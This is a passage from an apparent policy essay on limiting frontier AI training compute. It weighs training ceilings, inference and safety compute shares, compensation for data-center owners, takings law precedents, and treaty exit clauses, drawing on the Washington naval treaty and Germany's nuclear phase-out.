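The *Mutsu* also suggests that one exemption leads to others when rivals care about their relative strength. If the United States exempted Abilene, China could ask for permission to build a comparable cluster, since China's largest known site is less than a tenth as powerful. A treaty could offer China something else instead, but American negotiators should expect to make some concession in return for the exemption.

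Converting a training cluster to inference is cheaper than disarming a battleship, but less reliable. Navies had six months to remove the guns, fire-control instruments and other essential equipment from most condemned ships, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. A ship without guns could not easily return to service. A chip that moves from training to inference is unchanged, so its owner can move it back by loading different software. Inspectors would therefore have to keep watching converted clusters.

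Capital ships also lasted longer than AI chips. The treaty generally allowed a navy to replace a ship 20 years after its completion, whereas AI chips may lose most of their value in five. The governments that gave up the ships also owned them, so when they scrapped unfinished hulls, they lost what they had spent but saved the cost of completing and running the ships. A ceiling on training would impose losses on private companies and their lenders, who have no share in the savings and can go to court.

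### Reserving compute for customers

A government could control how developers divide their compute instead of limiting each run. The most detailed version of this idea is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. The group suggests that leading developers spend at least 70 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose results and code they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including experiments, training and internal use of AI.

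At Abilene, 5 percent is about 20,000 of the 403,000 chips, or 51,000 H100-equivalents. At 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole campus performs 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so the permitted share performs:

0.05 × 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. In 8-bit arithmetic the figure doubles to 2.6 × 10^26, and OpenAI would still need more than a year to reach 10^27 on its share of the campus. Those totals assume that OpenAI uses all of its share to train one model. If final training took only 10 to 23 percent of that compute, as at the three developers whose spending is known, the model would be trained with 1.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly as much as GPT-4.

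Published safety research would add to this, because it also teaches developers how to make models more capable. The forecasters assume that this effect equals another 5 percent of compute. Auditors would check that a company had published the work, because the forecasters consider it too hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The forecasters would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked.

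A developer could evade the inference requirement by selling inference to a friendly company, having it generate training data, and buying the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Auditors with employee-level access would check that the customers were real. Commenters on the project's post objected that companies now grant such access voluntarily and can withdraw it, and that no existing US statute clearly lets an agency allocate compute. Both objections suggest that the plan needs an act of Congress.

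A share also differs from a ceiling because the permitted amount grows with the developer's total compute. A company with ten million H100-equivalents could use 500,000 of them under the 5 percent rule and pass 10^27 FLOP in 39 days of 8-bit training. Owners may like this, since every new data center would let them use more compute for training, but the government would have to lower the percentage as companies built more. The forecasters would adjust the shares based on measured model capabilities.

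felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes an absolute cap on each company's yearly research compute instead. A progressive tax would apply just below the cap, and a separate ceiling on single training runs would serve as a backstop. A company could try to evade the first cap by splitting itself into several firms or by labeling research as inference. The backstop helps because a large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

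The allocation rule would leave owners with considerable losses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 34 percent of its compute budget on serving users. If OpenAI divided Abilene the same way, it would have to move 36 percent of the campus to inference and 25 percent to published safety work. Suppose the inference share keeps 80 percent of its value and the safety share keeps half, because safety research is useful to the developer but earns little directly. By the loss formula used earlier, the campus would lose about $6.1 billion, or 20 percent of its cost. If the safety work were worth nothing to OpenAI, the loss would be $10 billion.

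Those figures leave out the fall in rents when every developer sells more inference at once. Moving from 34 to 70 percent roughly doubles the supply. With a price elasticity of 2, rents would fall by about 30 percent unless demand grew in the meantime.

A stricter version requires 100 percent external inference, with any other compute left idle. The forecasters see this as a temporary pause that a government could order with little preparation. It would protect income from existing models but stop all training of new ones. They think even this might be too hard to verify at first between countries that don't trust each other, so each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Owners would then also lose the inference income that reserving compute for customers was meant to protect.

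### Ceilings that rise or fall

If a ceiling rises on a schedule, owners know when they can use their equipment for larger runs. For example, a ceiling could start at 2 × 10^27 FLOP and double every year, reaching 1.6 × 10^28 after three years. OpenAI could immediately train a somewhat larger model than Astra and plan for later ones. Lenders would know that newer, faster chips would still have some value for training.

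This ceiling costs owners little, but it also slows progress only modestly. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute under this ceiling grows sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress continues at 69 percent of its former pace, compared with about 42 percent under a fixed ceiling.

Advocates of a gradually rising ceiling argue that it uses time better than a short pause. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on training, so developers can make a large jump when it ends. felipecalerof calls this accumulated potential an overhang and concludes that a six-month pause might add no time at the level of capability where preparation is most useful. A slowly rising ceiling lets developers use some of that potential as it builds up. In the example, though, the largest training runs grow eightfold in three years under the ceiling, whereas without it they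 would have grown 91-fold at the long-run rate. Lifting the ceiling at that point could still allow a jump of more than tenfold.

That estimate may be too high, because companies that couldn't use larger clusters for training would probably order fewer chips. But clusters built for inference would also add to the overhang. AI Futures Project describes compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development as "dry tinder", because it could produce very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. A larger possible jump gives a government more to gain by leaving the agreement.

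A ceiling could instead start high and fall. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues also phases in its limits, though they end far below 10^27 FLOP. Delay reduces the loss to existing owners because their chips lose value with age anyway. At the depreciation rate assumed earlier, Abilene would be worth about $16 billion after three years. If a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP took effect then, the direct loss would be about $1 billion in the mild case and $6.8 billion in the severe one, half the loss from an immediate ceiling. If it took effect after five years, the losses would be $0.4 billion and $2.6 billion.

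Owners get this relief because they can do their largest runs in the years before the ceiling falls. The public bears the risk from those runs, and lowering the ceiling afterward doesn't remove the models they produced. A falling ceiling makes more sense if the danger lies well above the starting ceiling and governments need time to build an inspectorate, and much less if the next generation of models is already dangerous.

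### Paying the owners

Compensation could make a low ceiling acceptable to owners without weakening it, but the amount depends on facts that only the owners know. Abilene's direct loss from a ceiling of 10^27 was $1.9 billion in the mild case and $13.1 billion in the severe one, and any owner asking for compensation would describe something close to the severe case.

To discourage owners from exaggerating their losses, a government could reserve the right to buy a site at the reduced value they claim. Suppose Abilene's owners claimed that a ceiling had reduced the value of the campus from $31.2 billion to $18.1 billion. The government would pay them the $13.1 billion difference and could then choose whether to buy the campus for another $18.1 billion. Owners who had overstated the loss would risk having to sell the campus for less than it was worth.

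Buying clusters outright would cost much more at first, perhaps $132 billion for the capacity already running at the eight largest sites. The government would get most of this back if it rented the chips out for inference, so its net cost would be the clusters' fall in value. But a government that owned gigawatt clusters could train large models on them, and other signatories might trust it less than a private company that inspectors could fine.

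Public money could also pay for the safety share. Abilene's chips lose about $5 billion of value a year, so a quarter of them would cost about $1.25 billion a year in lost value, plus electricity and staff. The AI Futures forecasters would let companies meet their obligation by donating compute to outside safety organizations. If the government rented that compute instead, the rent would replace part of the developer's lost income. A tax on research compute, like the one felipecalerof suggests, could fund part of the rent.

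All these payments would encourage companies to build more if they applied to future sites. A treaty could prevent that by covering only money that owners had spent, or could no longer avoid spending, before governments announced the plan.

### What courts might require

Governments may choose to pay owners more than the law requires, but owners would bargain with their legal claims in mind. The president could not settle those claims alone, because American data centers are private property and courts decide property claims, as Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

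The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A restriction on how an owner uses property can sometimes also count as a taking. The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court considered the size of the economic loss, the owner's reasonable "investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city because the owner could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

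Abilene would be in a similar position under a training ceiling. It could still serve customers, and the direct loss would be between 6 and 42 percent of its cost. In *Penn Central*, the Court cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75 percent or more of their property's value without compensation. It also refused to treat the air above the station as a separate property that the city had taken completely. A cluster's owner would probably also fail if it argued that the right to do large training runs was a separate property.

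In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had banned construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared new rules. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically a taking, partly because land regains its value when a ban ends. Chips don't regain their value, and a 32-month halt would use up more than half of a five-year life. Chip owners would therefore have a better argument than the landowners had, but they would still have to explain why income from inference was not enough.

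Owners who financed a cluster after a ceiling was announced would have a weaker claim, because they could hardly have expected unlimited training. They would still have some claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that acquiring property after a restriction takes effect does not by itself bar a lawsuit.

If the government took chips through a forced sale, it would normally owe their market value, no matter when the owner bought them. Requiring companies to publish safety research could expose trade secrets, which can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker could seek compensation for data it gave the government while the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law. A publication rule limited to future research would therefore be legally safer than one that forced companies to reveal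 old work.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a more encouraging precedent for owners. Parliament extended the operating lives of the country's reactors in late 2010, then reversed itself in 2011 after the Fukushima accident and set closing dates for all of them. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the phase-out was largely lawful and was not an expropriation. But it held that the state had to provide a remedy for investments companies had made in justified reliance on the extension in the few months before the reversal.

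The court also protected the quotas that a 2002 phase-out law had set for how much more electricity each reactor could produce. Two companies, Vattenfall and RWE, could no longer use all of theirs. Parliament could solve this by paying the companies or by letting reactors run longer. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion. Only about €143 million, or 6 percent, was for investments made in reliance on the extension. Nearly all the rest was for the unused quotas.

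On this reasoning, the owners of a cluster financed before a ceiling was announced would have a strong claim only if they had relied on a specific promise about training. Political support for new data centers is a weaker basis for a claim, because the centers could still operate under a ceiling. Owners of a cluster financed after the announcement would have almost no claim based on reliance. However, the treaty could create new claims if it gave each developer a fixed allowance of FLOP, or exempted a site for ten years, and later withdrew that right. The owners would then be in a position similar to that of Vattenfall and RWE. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in the original law that allowances and exemptions may end early.

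Foreign investors may also be able to sue under an investment treaty. Many of these treaties let them bring claims against a government before an international tribunal for expropriation or unfair treatment. Vattenfall, a Swedish company, brought such a claim for about €4.7 billion over the German phase-out and dropped it as part of the settlement. Tribunals have often accepted general rules that serve a public purpose, but an investor has a stronger claim if the government gave it a specific assurance.

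Few of the known owners of the American sites could use this route. SoftBank is Japanese and Nscale is British, and the United States has no investment treaty with either country that allows such a claim. A company might restructure to acquire the nationality of a country whose treaty does, but it would have to do so early. In 2015 a tribunal refused to hear Philip Morris's case against Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after the dispute became foreseeable.

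| Legal route | Cluster financed before the announcement | Cluster financed after it |
|---|---|---|
| US takings law | probably no payment while inference remains legal; stronger if losses are extreme | weaker, but not automatically barred |
| Germany's approach | payment possible if owners relied on a specific promise or lost a quota | very unlikely without a new promise |
| Investment treaties | only for foreign owners with a suitable treaty; strongest with a specific assurance | weak, especially after a late restructuring |

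These claims could matter in negotiations even if most would fail. A lawsuit over a $31 billion campus can last for years, and a government may prefer to settle.

### Exit and revision clauses

Lenders want to know how long a ceiling will last and who can change it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct study of the first question. It assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a compute limit, and it recommends a five-year term during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties had not accepted any conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

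A five-year term suits lenders who finance chips. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom also last five years, so a loan made when the agreement began could be nearly repaid before the first scheduled decision. The term is short for buildings, since Meta guaranteed the residual value of Hyperion for 16 years of operation, long enough for three such decisions.

The four-month exit offers much less certainty. Finke chose it for security reasons, in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit. Companies have built a large AI data center in as little as four months, so members would need to be free to respond within about that time. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936, which gave the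 other navies time to prepare after Japan gave notice in 1934.

An exit would be less risky for lenders to existing clusters than this comparison suggests. Without the ceiling, their borrowers could use the chips for large training runs again, and demand for computing capacity would probably rise. The main danger would be a rush to buy newer chips, which would make the old ones obsolete sooner. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to expire could prepare in advance, so the rush might begin before the agreement ends.

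A lower ceiling would hurt lenders more, and an exit clause doesn't protect them. Finke's model covers only increases. The naval treaty let any party call a conference if changed circumstances affected its security, and it planned another after eight years to consider new technology. But any amendment needed mutual agreement. The same rule for AI would reassure lenders because a single government could block a cut, even if better algorithms had made the cut necessary.

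*AI 2040*, a longer plan by the AI Futures forecasters, would leave lenders with a more basic uncertainty if its critics are right. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has much detail about making compute visible to governments but no procedures for making decisions. A bank can't estimate the risk a decision poses to its loan unless the agreement specifies how decisions are made, such as who votes and how many votes are needed.

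Advance notice of a cut in the ceiling would help lenders, but developers could use the time to train under the old ceiling. With four months' notice, the Abilene cluster could perform another 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. With two years' notice, which the naval treaty required for withdrawal, it could perform 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for several runs just below a ceiling of 10^28.

An agreement could promise lenders a minimum ceiling instead of a long notice period. It could set the ceiling at 10^28 FLOP and allow cuts at short notice, but promise not to go below 10^27 for five years except in an emergency defined in advance. Banks would then lend as if 10^27 already applied. In the mild case this would lower their valuation of Abilene by about 6 percent, before any fall in rents. Governments would have to be fairly confident that models trained with 10^27 FLOP would stay safe for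 those five years. Otherwise they would need an emergency clause so broad that lenders would discount the promise.
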